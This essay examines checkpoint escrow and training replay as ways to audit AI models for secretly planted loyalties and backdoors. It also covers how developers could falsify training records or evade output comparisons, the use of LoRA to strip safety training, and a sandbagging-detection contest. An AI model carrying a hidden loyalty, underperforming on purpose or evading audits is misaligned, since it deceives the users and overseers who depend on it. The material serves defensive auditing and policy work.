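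Innocent changes complicate comparisons even within one company. Post-training alters a model's tone, refusals, programming skills and knowledge of many subjects, often at once, whereas in most of these experiments the planted behaviour was the main change. Even when the signal is strong, the methods only describe a change and don't show whether it was innocent. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a model fine-tuned for a legitimate reason to talk about whales would probably look much like their backdoored one. Similarly, a developer that had trained its model on thousands of real tenders would have a good explanation for why the contractor's name appeared in the results.

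The largest gap is between the models in these studies and the ones that worry Forethought. Lamerton and Roger's biggest loyal model had 32 billion parameters, and its loyalty applied only under narrow conditions. The 70-billion-parameter model with 52 false beliefs wasn't loyal to anyone. No published comparison has tested whether it can detect a sophisticated loyalty in a frontier model, where the model looks for its own opportunities to serve its principal. A loyalty that affects many decisions might leave a larger trace than a password that affects one. It might equally produce no telltale words, only slightly different judgements on many subjects.

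### An experiment that would settle it

A contest between teams could settle most of this. The organisers would put a large open model through a complete post-training run, including reinforcement learning. A team of attackers would add a flexible loyalty to a principal of their choice in some copies. The attackers would know that the auditors were going to compare checkpoints, and could use every trick in the table. In some cases they would start during pretraining, before the first saved checkpoint. Other copies would be controls, trained on as much material about the same principal but with no loyalty.

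Every auditing team would get the same time and money, but access would differ across four groups. The first would have only the deployed model, the second would also have the base model, and the third would have the base model and 64 checkpoints after it. The fourth would have the training data and logs but no old checkpoints. The organisers would record how often each group named the principal, how accurately it dated the change, and how often it accused a control. If the base model raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, about 40 audits per group would usually be enough to show that the improvement was not luck. That makes 160 audits, so AI agents would have to do most of them, as they did for Minder and colleagues.

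Kocher and colleagues describe a modest precedent, a contest in which auditors examined five models to find out which were deliberately underperforming, and on which tasks. The auditors classified one of the five correctly.

If the teams with 64 checkpoints did no better than those with the base model alone, a custodian could store a handful of files per model instead of dozens. If the teams with the training data did best even against attackers who disguised the data, the money should go to inspectors. If old checkpoints gave no advantage over the deployed model alone, the case for checkpoint escrow would be much weaker. Success with an open model would still leave some doubt about frontier models. To remove that doubt, a leading developer would have to run the contest on its own model, with outsiders choosing the principals and scoring the results.

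## Whether the deposited record is the real training history

Comparing two checkpoints is informative only if the model in use was actually trained from the older one. Neither a deposit nor a hash can establish that, because the file may have been false from the start.

The ministry's supplier could falsify the history in two places, one of which is between two deposits. Suppose it deposits a checkpoint at step 1,000 of a post-training stage and another at step 1,180, with hashes of the data it claims to have used in between. If someone added a few hundred unlisted conversations to the training data, both checkpoints would be genuine but the data record would be false. The auditor would see that the preference for the contractor appeared between the two checkpoints, find nothing in the listed data to explain it, and perhaps conclude that it was accidental.

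The supplier could also hide training after the last deposit. It could deposit a model honestly, train a copy a little further in private, and deploy that copy. The archive would be accurate but would omit the only training that mattered to the audit.

### Rerunning part of the training

The main way to check the training between two deposits is to replay it. Training is a calculation, so anyone with the same inputs should be able to repeat it. The inputs are the starting weights, the training examples in their original order, the settings (such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights), the optimizer state, and the random number generator seeds.

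The developer hashes all of this during training and deposits the hashes. *SciCheck* then chooses which interval to check, using random numbers that did not exist when the hashes were deposited, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The auditor loads the checkpoint from the start of that interval, runs the listed examples through the training software, and compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint from the end. If the weights match, the listed data and settings explain the change. They won't match if the developer used other data or never did the training.

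Each interval starts where the previous one ended, so an auditor who replayed them all would trace the model back to its initial weights. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes, she would also have to run a statistical test to confirm that those weights were random. Without it, she couldn't rule out that the developer started from a model it had already trained on something else.

Replaying everything would take about as much computation as training the model, so auditors would normally check a sample, which can easily miss a small fraud. *ReplayAudit* gives the odds for a run of 200 steps with ten random checks. The auditor has a 41% chance of picking at least one false step if there are ten, and a 5% chance if there is only one. Replaying the steps after a false one doesn't expose it, because the developer calculated them correctly from the altered weights.

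A complaint greatly improves the odds. In the ministry case, the auditor already knows that the preference appeared within 180 particular steps, so she can replay only those.

A match gives the auditor a list of training data that she can trust, and she can search it for the contractor's name. For someone investigating a loyalty, this is probably the best reason to do a replay. The list may still include poisoned conversations, and the replay would not help her recognise poison that looks like ordinary text, as in subliminal learning.

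### Why an honest rerun can give different weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. A machine that keeps three significant figures, for example, adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of chip split them differently. The resulting differences start in the last digits, but they can grow because each training step starts from the previous step's weights.

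*OPEN-1B* describes several other causes. Some chips multiply and add in a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. The random number generators on different chips produce different sequences from the same seed. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine.

If the auditor accepts small differences, a cheater can hide changes within the allowance. Researchers later found ways to forge the records in early schemes of this type, known as proof-of-learning.

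*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the differences instead. The developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits or fewer. Two chips usually disagree only in the digits that the rounding removes. When a value is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, however, one chip may round up and the other down, so the developer logs its choice and the auditor copies it. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for an image-recognition network with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million.

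If the auditor's weights still differ from the developer's, the two sides compare hashes of their checkpoints, halving the range each time, until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then needs to examine only a short stretch of training. A developer that refuses to provide a hash in time fails the audit.

The method was an important step, but leading developers train mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer because it is much faster. Training in 64 bits would be very expensive.

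*OPEN-1B* makes every type of chip add numbers in the same order, so anyone can replay the pretraining of its 1.6-billion-parameter model, one step at a time, on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer. The order of the training examples does not depend on the number of machines, so one device can work through a step that 48 chips originally shared. Replaying the whole run on one device would take far too long, so the plan is for many volunteers to certify a few steps each. The software ran about five times slower than an optimised equivalent, and hashing the model's state at every step reduced its speed by another fifth.

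*OVIG* tolerates differences between the original training and a replay, up to a limit based on honest runs. To set the limit, someone runs the agreed training on several types of chip and records how much the gradients (the adjustments the software calculates at each step) vary. If a later replay differs by more than this, the provider fails. In tests on ten graphics chips, honest intervals failed at most 1.1% of the time. No attack succeeded, even one designed to stay within the limit. Each of three earlier methods failed to detect that attack in at least one setting. *OVIG* remained reliable with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, which is encouraging for an archive that holds only a few dozen checkpoints.

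However, the limit is only as reliable as its calibration. *OVIG* assumes that the model's owner, or someone the owner appoints, calibrates it honestly. If the developer is under suspicion, the custodian would have to calibrate it instead.

### ReplayAudit's test on language models

*ReplayAudit* (November 2026) is the most detailed recent test of replay on language models. It covers the case where a client pays a provider to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the provider did the agreed work. All of its experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

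Before training, the two sides fix the base model, the data and the settings. During training, the provider hashes a record of each step, which includes the loss, the learning rate and the size of the weight change. It also saves full checkpoints at regular intervals, every five steps in the main tests. At the end it seals the records, so it can't alter any of them without changing the final hash.

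The auditor then ranks the steps by how unusual their losses and weight changes were. She draws about four-fifths of her checks at random from the most unusual 15% of steps, and the rest from all the steps she has not yet picked. For each step picked, she loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, replays the training up to that step, and requires the result to match the recorded one bit for bit.

In the main demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false weight change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The audit selected ten steps at random. The first seven passed, but at the eighth, step 35, the provider had reported a weight change of zero and the replay gave 0.085, so the audit stopped. It had replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.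 Separate checks aimed at the other two faults also caught them, and a run without planted faults passed.

Ranking the steps sometimes saved work and sometimes wasted it. The researchers calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of selecting a false step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Fault | Checks with plain random sampling | Checks with ranking | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
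| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Updates skipped at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

None of the skipped updates had ranked among the most unusual steps, so most of the checks examined the wrong steps. The researchers also had to know where the faults were to set these numbers. Someone training a loyalty into a model would presumably mix it into ordinary batches so that no step stood out. An auditor would probably do better with plain random sampling unless a complaint pointed her to an interval.

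The researchers replayed 2,100 training steps on matching equipment, using models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. Making exact replay possible slowed training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the provider's overhead was 13.4% on texts of 512 tokens and 49.9% on texts of 2,048 tokens. Nearly all of this came from forcing the chips to calculate in a fixed way, while hashing and saving the records added less than 1%.

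For each interval, the auditor needs the unencrypted model, checkpoints and training examples, as well as the same type of chip and the same software used in training. A client fine-tuning on its own data can easily agree to that, but a frontier developer would be revealing some of its most valuable secrets.

Getting matching chips is especially difficult when an audit takes place years later, because data centres may have scrapped the ones that trained the model. The custodian could avoid this by replaying a sample of training intervals within weeks of each deposit and keeping the results, although nobody would yet know which intervals a future complaint would concern.

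### Proving the training without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the developer prove, without showing the auditor anything secret, that the committed data and settings turned one committed checkpoint into the next. As of late 2026, this works only on a small scale. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network.

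Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report faster progress on fine-tuning. A system called VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one LoRA step on one small batch for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proofs for 180 steps would take 12.5 hours. But the ministry's model is about 75 times larger, and its developer would have used much larger batches and probably trained all the weights.

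Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design in June 2026. The developer would commit to its data, its starting weights and a description of the training step, and would hash some of the intermediate results as it trained. If an auditor challenged a step, the developer would rerun it on its own chips and prove only that a random sample of the results followed from the committed inputs. Network devices like those in Cankaya's design would keep the developer from inventing results for a run that never took place.

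They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away. Nobody has measured these figures, and the paper lists thirteen unsolved problems. The design covers only pretraining of models that use all their weights for every token. It leaves out reinforcement learning, so it could not detect a loyalty that an insider added during that part of post-training.

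### From the archive to the model in use

Replay can only check the training that a developer declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for undeclared training as a separate task, which involves compute accounting. The ministry may only need to know that the model it uses is the last one in the archive, because a secret training run can affect its tenders only if the resulting weights end up in that model.

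The simplest check is the hash comparison in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. It relies on an independent company owning the machines, because a developer with its own data centres could report the correct hash while running something else.

Even a genuine match covers only the weights. Someone could make the same model favour the contractor by adding a hidden instruction to every request, so the check has to include the instructions and the surrounding software. Developers may also serve a compressed copy, with the weights rounded to fewer bits, and its hash will differ from the deposited one even if nobody has tampered with the model. If the developer also deposits the conversion program, the custodian can make the compressed copy independently and compare its hash with that of the served copy.

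If no independent party can inspect the machines, an auditor can compare the models' outputs. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes sending the same secret inputs to the deployed model and to a copy that someone else holds, then comparing their next-token probabilities. It recommends inputs unlike anything in the pretraining data, because some evidence suggests that different models give different probabilities for these. The comparison requires either a deposited copy of the weights or a developer willing to run it on a committed file.

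One obstacle is that developers may add noise or watermarks to their models' outputs to make copying harder. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests that developers could disclose these methods to whoever does the checking. The auditor also needs a strict tolerance, because a loose comparison would treat Lamerton and Roger's loyal models as identical to the originals. With thousands of queries, a small but consistent difference should still be distinguishable from random noise.

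Inputs that distinguish models well are also easy to recognise. A developer could send any strange strings of text it received to the unaltered model and everything else to the altered one. Ordinary tenders sent from the ministry's own account would be harder to recognise as tests, but the auditor would need more of them.

Attested hardware could in principle close both gaps. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a system that uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component in most servers that measures a machine's software as it starts and can sign a certificate of the results. The system issues a certificate that ties a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. If the serving machine had to certify its weights in the same way, a user could trace an answer back to the model's training data. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning on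 public data with one cloud provider. No independent party had audited the system, and it could not detect poisoned data.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest running a model in an enclave during both audits and customer use, and confirming that the code and weights are the same. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the guarantees are worthless if an attacker extracts the secret signing key from even one chip. In a loyalty investigation, the suspect may own the chips and have years of physical access to them.

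Frequent updates make all three methods harder. A developer that updates the model every week creates 52 versions a year, each of which needs a new deposit and a new entry on the list of approved hashes. An auditor comparing answers would see a mismatch whenever the deposited copy was a few days out of date. She might learn to ignore mismatches, and a culprit could exploit that. Attestation works better because the certificate identifies the exact version, but someone still has to confirm that version is in the archive.

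A simple rule would be that developers can't deploy weights until the custodian has them. That would delay urgent repairs, such as a fix for a newly discovered jailbreak, so the agreement might allow developers to make the deposit up to a day late in emergencies. Developers also serve different versions to different users at the same time, and two years later the auditor will need to know which version reviewed a particular bid. Each response would therefore have to include a version identifier, and the ministry would have to keep it. Tang's proposal to put a hash in the model's name would allow this kind of labeling.

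### What an auditor could say

| What the auditor has confirmed | What she can say | What she can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The deposited file matches its hash | The file existed by the recorded date and has not changed since | It has nothing to do with the deployed model |
| The two models' weights are related | They share some training history | The developer hid or invented steps between them |
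| A random sample of intervals replays correctly | The listed data and settings explain those intervals | The records for other intervals are false |
| Every interval since the base model replays correctly | The last deposit descends from the base model through the listed training | The listed data contain poison, or the base model already had the fault |
| The ministry's machines also run the last deposit | The ministry is using a model with this history | Other customers have a different model, or the ministry had one last month |

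How far down the table she has to go depends on what she wants to claim. She needs no archive to tell the ministry that its model is biased. To say that the bias arose in a certain month, she needs dated checkpoints and some evidence that they belong to the same series. Small differences in weights between neighbouring checkpoints would be fairly persuasive evidence. Before claiming that particular data caused the bias, or that the developer concealed data, she should replay the training interval.

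A replay can also fail because a chip made an error without any warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing these errors from deliberate tampering as an unsolved problem. Such an error would probably affect an isolated step, whereas unlisted data spread over 180 steps should cause mismatches throughout. The auditor should therefore replay the neighbouring steps before she accuses anyone.

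### Replaying a frontier training run

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of partial replay as medium and expect it to take one to five years to develop. The cost of replaying part of a frontier model's training depends mainly on how far apart the checkpoints are. The ministry's supplier deposited 21 checkpoints from pretraining, counting the base model, so each interval covers about 5% of pretraining. If pretraining cost $100 million, replaying one interval would cost roughly $5 million, several times the price of an ordinary audit.

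*SciCheck* offers a way around this. The developer keeps closely spaced checkpoints for a short time, the verifier draws some intervals at random, and the developer deletes the other checkpoints. Suppose the developer divides pretraining into 1,000 short segments and the custodian draws ten, which would cost about $1 million to replay. If the developer had falsified ten of the 1,000, the custodian would have only a 10% chance of drawing at least one of them. For a 90% chance, it would have to replay about 200 segments, a fifth of the whole run. *OPEN-1B* makes the same objection to checking by sample, since a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Random replay would therefore work mainly as a deterrent, and only if the penalty for a false record was severe.

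The developer would also have to train in a repeatable way from the start. Estimates of how much this slows training vary widely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, well below the figures in *ReplayAudit*. They also warn that one common way of dividing a large model among chips has no efficient repeatable version yet. Repeatability across different types of chip, as in *OPEN-1B*, slows training far more. A developer spending $100 million on a run might accept a 5% slowdown under legal pressure, but is unlikely to accept a fivefold one.

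The auditor and the developer also have to agree on whose machines to use for the replay. Training a trillion-parameter model takes hundreds of chips just to hold the model and its optimizer state. The auditor can't use the developer's data centre without trusting the developer, and the developer won't send its weights and data to a data centre it doesn't trust. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust, but say this would be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can physically secure. They add that researchers still need tests to detect code and data that a developer has designed to fool a partial replay.

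Reinforcement learning may be the hardest stage to verify. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples exist before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model writes them as it goes. An exact replay would have to reproduce every answer and score, including the results of any web searches or programs the model used. It might be more practical to log the answers and scores, replay only the weight updates, and check separately that the earlier checkpoint could plausibly have written those answers and that the scoring code gives those scores. No one seems to have tested this on a large model. The 180 steps in the ministry case come from a stage where code scored the model's answers, so the auditor would need this kind of replay.

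An escrow agreement that provides for replay has to be in place before training begins. If the developer did not fix the order of its calculations, log their results and save the optimizer state during training, it can't supply these records two years later, even if it wants to cooperate.

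## How much risk an extra copy adds

The most obvious objection to checkpoint escrow is that even a simple deposit of weights gives thieves a second place to steal them from. An archive complete enough for replay would be an especially valuable target, because it would hold a model's weights at dozens of points in training, along with the data and code that produced them.

### What a thief would gain

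*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why thieves would target a model's weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who has the weights avoids that expense. He still needs enough chips to run the model and its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the file. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. He can use the model without anyone monitoring him or closing his account, and nobody can recall the file once he has copied it.

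If the deposit includes the version that customers use, all of this applies from the first day. An older model loses value as free models catch up with it. RAND sees no point in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download, and a stolen model that is worse than the free ones is also worth little to a thief. But an old checkpoint can still help someone attack newer models descended from it. An attacker can study it in private for ways past its refusals, some of which may also work on the current model. A thief who has the base model could also use subliminal learning to prepare poisoned text for later models built on it. A deposit can therefore remain useful to attackers until the developer has retired every model descended from it.

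A base model has never learnt to refuse harmful requests, but this adds little to the risk of depositing it, because refusals give little protection against someone who has the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites research that used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, to undo the safety training of a Llama chat model with 70 billion parameters. It also describes WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned an openly available model on data about malware. A thief who takes a base model doesn't have to remove refusals, but he has to teach it to follow instructions, and it lacks any skills the developer added through reinforcement learning. A rival company with its own post-training methods might still prefer it to the finished model.

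The records needed for replay are also valuable because they can show how a model was made. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which are hard to protect because they are scattered across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A replay archive would collect much of this in one place. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for "capability reconstruction", where someone learns enough about how a model was made to build a similar one. A custodian could reduce this risk by storing the training records at a different site from the weights, under different keys.

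### When the custodian is the thief

The custodian's own staff might sell a checkpoint, run it for their own use, or search it for ways to manipulate the customers who rely on the model. If an auditor finds the password that activates a backdoor, anyone at the custodian who sees her report could use it. RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired, and a small escrow company may have few people who could notice any of these.

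A single custodian holding checkpoints from every leading developer would be a more attractive target than any one developer. Its director would also have the kind of power that checkpoint escrow is supposed to stop chief executives from abusing. Spreading the deposits among several custodians avoids both problems, but each custodian then needs first-rate security. Storing hashes elsewhere wouldn't reveal whether a custodian had copied the weights. If the custodian is a public body, its government might also seize the weights, which is as much a legal question as a security one.

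### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a log of who accessed them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, checks for stray copies |
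| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central storage sites, access only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, no system for recovering keys, eight independent layers |

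The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for AI data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026, but its publication doesn't show that anyone meets it.

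Public evidence about developers' current security levels consists mostly of informed guesses. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. RAND wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the kind of measures its lower levels require. If these estimates are right, a determined state could probably steal the weights from the developer today, and an archive at SL3 would give it another opportunity.

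There seems to be no published assessment of a regulator, court or escrow company on this scale. The record of public bodies is mixed at best. RAND mentions security breaches at several American intelligence agencies, a breach at the Office of Personnel Management that it calls the largest of federal data in US history, and the theft of a Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop that held records on 17.5 million people. These cases are old and the agencies may have improved, but a public body should have to prove its security before it receives any frontier weights.

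The attack routes in RAND's report include extra copies that are guarded less carefully than the main one, such as training checkpoints left over after a run. Escrow would add a copy if the developer kept its own. But a developer that doesn't need its intermediate checkpoints could delete them after the deposit, and they might be safer in a well-run archive than in a forgotten folder on a research server.

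SL5 rules out any system for recovering keys, and RAND is particularly worried about "break glass" access, which lets someone in a legal or compliance department get past every other defence in an emergency. Checkpoint escrow requires very similar access, because an auditor must be able to open the archive when the developer refuses. A developer aiming for SL5 could fairly object that depositing its current model would create a copy that doesn't meet the standard. The objection is weaker for a model that has been out of date for years and no longer needs that level of protection.

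### The chance of losing either copy

Suppose that over the life of the archive there is a 10% chance that someone steals the weights from the developer, and an independent 2% chance that someone steals them from the custodian. The chance that both copies stay safe is 0.9 × 0.98, or 88.2%, so the chance of at least one theft is 11.8%, which is 1.8 percentage points higher than it would be without the deposit.

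If the same attackers tend to succeed at both places, the total risk is closer to 10%, because someone who already has the file gains nothing from stealing it again. The greater worry is that attackers will target whichever place is easier to break into. A custodian may have a clean record only because it has never held anything worth stealing, in which case the 2% estimate would be far too low.

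The custodian's security also matters more as the developer's improves. If the developer reduces its risk to 1% and the custodian's stays at 2%, the total is about 3%, so the archive has tripled the risk. An escrow agreement should therefore require the custodian to keep up with the developer's security, instead of fixing a standard at signing.

### Encrypting the deposit and splitting the key

The custodian doesn't need to be able to read what it stores. The developer can encrypt each checkpoint before sending it, so that a thief who breaks into the archive gets two terabytes of unreadable data. The remaining problem is protecting the key, which is only about 32 bytes long. If the custodian has the key, encryption does little against a dishonest employee, and if the developer has the only copy, the developer can block an audit by losing it.

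A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 avoids both problems by splitting the key among several holders. For a key that any three of five holders can restore, the software treats the key as a number s, picks two random numbers a and b, and forms the curve

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

It gives the first holder f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(5). Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out f(0), which is the key. With s = 7, a = 2 and b = 1, for example, the first three shares are 10, 15 and 22, and the holders recover the key as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two shares are not enough, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both points. (Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing at all about the key.)

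The five holders might be a court, a university, an auditing firm, a foreign regulator and the developer itself, which could then neither open the archive alone nor keep it closed. Suppose that each holder has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least three of them are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

A thief would also need the encrypted file. If he has a 2% chance of getting it, and this is independent too, his chance of getting both is about 0.002%. In the earlier example, the deposit would then raise the total risk from 10% to 10.002%.

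These figures are illustrative, and they depend heavily on the holders failing independently. Holders who use the same secure device share its flaws, and a government may pressure three of them at once. Suppose each holder's risk is still 5%, but half of it comes from a single event that would compromise all five. The chance of losing the key is then about 2.5%, more than twenty times higher than if the holders failed independently. Choosing holders in different countries, with different equipment, probably improves security more than adding a sixth or seventh holder.

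The risk also grows over time. If each holder has a 5% risk of being compromised per year and the shares never change, each has a 40% chance of being compromised within ten years, and the chance that at least three are is 32%. Holders can reduce this risk by refreshing their shares every year. They jointly add a random curve that equals zero at x = 0, which changes every share but not the key, so shares from different years can't be combined to recover the key. If they also destroy the old shares and shut out any intruder, the ten-year risk falls from 32% to about 1.2%.

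The developer might also cheat by depositing a file that nobody can decrypt. The custodian would catch this when checking that each checkpoint loads, but that check requires decrypting the file. Doing the check at the developer's site, where the weights already are, may be safer. An independent inspector could load the checkpoint there, record its hash, and watch as a machine that both sides trust encrypts the file and distributes the shares. Cryptographers have also developed versions of Shamir's method that let holders confirm that their shares are consistent without revealing them.

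### Opening the archive for an audit

Splitting the key protects the deposit only while the weights stay encrypted. An auditor who wants to run the model needs the decrypted weights in a computer's memory, perhaps for weeks. If each audit carried a 1% chance of theft, two audits would bring the total risk in the example back to 11.8%, and five would bring it to 14.4%. How often the weights are decrypted, and under what conditions, may matter more than how the custodian stores them.

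Each checkpoint should therefore have its own key. In the ministry case, the auditor's search required at most seven tests, so the holders could have opened seven of the 65 checkpoints, plus a few neighbours, and left the rest sealed. Testing all 65 would have given her more reliable results but exposed the whole series. After an audit, the custodian should re-encrypt the opened checkpoints with new keys, in case anyone kept the old keys.

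Hurel and colleagues provide the most detailed advice on protecting weights from the people who test them. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the work. They rate read access to weights as a high risk for both theft and accidental exposure. Write access is riskier because an attacker could tamper with the model. Their example of accidental exposure is LLaMA, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network after Meta gave it to approved researchers in February 2023.

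They recommend secure enclaves, environments that don't let users export data, security checks on evaluators, and logs of each session. They also recommend credentials that expire automatically, since an account left open after an audit could be used to get back in. These measures would all suit an archive, but they assign most of the technical controls to the developer. In escrow, the custodian would have to take over those controls, or the developer being audited would be running the systems used to audit it. Their study excludes access by government regulators, so its ratings may not apply to a public custodian.

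Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, so that the weights never have to leave. They considered this unfeasible as a general rule, because states may fear espionage and no international body has the authority to send inspectors, so they recommended voluntary visits for now. Evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI under roughly this arrangement. In a loyalty audit, though, the developer's premises are where auditors would find it hardest to keep their suspicions secret.

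For remote work, Tlaie and Farrell favour enclaves, but in March 2025 they didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Google DeepMind's pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has since shown that enclaves can run at least a small commercial model. Tlaie and Farrell considered homomorphic encryption far from ready for modern language models. It would otherwise be ideal for an archive, because it allows calculations on encrypted data, so nobody would ever have to decrypt the weights. They also recommend confidentiality agreements with clear penalties, as long as these don't silence whistleblowers.

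### Vaults, delays and sealed rooms

The simplest protection for a closed archive is to keep it offline. To steal encrypted drives from a vault, a thief has to enter the building or recruit someone inside. Networks that are supposed to be isolated are less safe than drives on a shelf. One of RAND's experts said that automated tests on secret government networks detected unintended communication with the outside about 300 times a year. RAND also cites a count of 17 malware families that had crossed air gaps on USB devices. Loading the drives might take a few days, which hardly matters in an audit that lasts months. But offline storage gives no protection once the drives are connected to the auditor's machines.

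The developer could also deposit a hash of the checkpoint immediately and hand over the file a year or two later, when a thief would gain less from it. But a guilty executive could destroy the file in the meantime. Depositing the encrypted file immediately and the key later has the same weakness, because the executive could destroy the key.

Delaying the deposit does the least harm for the version in service, because the developer can't easily delete it while customers are using it. The custodian could check that version against its hash and take the file when the developer withdraws the model. But the security gain is limited, because the last few checkpoints before the final one would be almost as valuable to a thief, and an auditor needs those deposited promptly.

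The third option is a sealed computing facility, where auditors send in code and receive only small results. RAND's SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If the line out of the facility carried one megabit per second, a ten-megabyte report would take 80 seconds to send, while the two terabytes of one checkpoint would take 185 days. A thief could round the weights to four bits each, which would make the copy slightly worse but reduce the time to 46 days. Someone would probably notice a line running at full capacity for six weeks. Still, some of RAND's experts thought such limits were very useful, while others thought they were ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

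The limit would not protect the key, which someone could copy out in a fraction of a second. The encrypted files should therefore stay somewhere else, so that a leaked key is useless without a second break-in. The custodian also has to review the auditor's code. RAND points out that a program that reads a single weight looks harmless, but someone could run it repeatedly to extract every weight. Reviewing every program slows down an auditor who chooses each test based on the results of the last one. A fixed set of approved tools would be quicker. One such tool could compare two checkpoints' internal activity and return only the largest differences.

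An audit facility on the developer's campus would avoid sending decrypted weights anywhere new, but the developer being audited would control the building and its power supply. If the custodian kept the encrypted archive elsewhere, the developer could interrupt an audit but not destroy the evidence. A facility run by the custodian would prevent such interference, but it would need enough chips to run a frontier model and security to match the developer's. The campus is probably the better choice for a current model. Theft of a retired model matters less, so the custodian's site could be used to give the auditor more independence.

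### The dispute over encryption keys in the 1990s

Governments have proposed escrow for sensitive secrets before. In 1993, the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each keep half of each device's key, and investigators with a warrant could combine the halves to listen to calls. The public did not want the chip, and the administration moved on to plans in which private companies would hold the keys.

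In 1997, Hal Abelson and ten other cryptographers and computer scientists criticised all such plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They argued that adding a second way to reach the data makes a system less secure, however carefully its designers work. Employees of the key holders could abuse their access, and a store of many people's keys would attract attackers. Escrow would also force people to keep keys that good practice told them to destroy after each conversation. These arguments all apply to checkpoints, and the last applies especially to intermediate ones, which a security-conscious developer might prefer to delete.

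Much of their case, however, was about scale and speed. The government wanted access at any hour, within about two hours of a request and without the user's knowledge. Doing this for millions of users would have involved thousands of key holders and police agencies around the world, and the group doubted that anyone could build such a system securely. Checkpoint escrow would involve perhaps a dozen developers and a few hundred files. Auditors don't need a two-year-old checkpoint within two hours, so five key holders can take a week to examine a request. The developer can also know about the audit.

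The two schemes also differ in whom they expose. Clipper would have weakened ordinary people's privacy to catch a few criminals, who could have used other encryption. Checkpoint escrow would expose a large company whose training runs are hard to hide and whose product may be advising a government.

A small checkpoint archive has fewer ways to fail than a store of telephone keys, but a single failure would do far more damage. A stolen telephone key exposes one person's calls, and that person can get a new key. Someone who steals a frontier model gets everything it can do, and the developer can't change the stolen copy.

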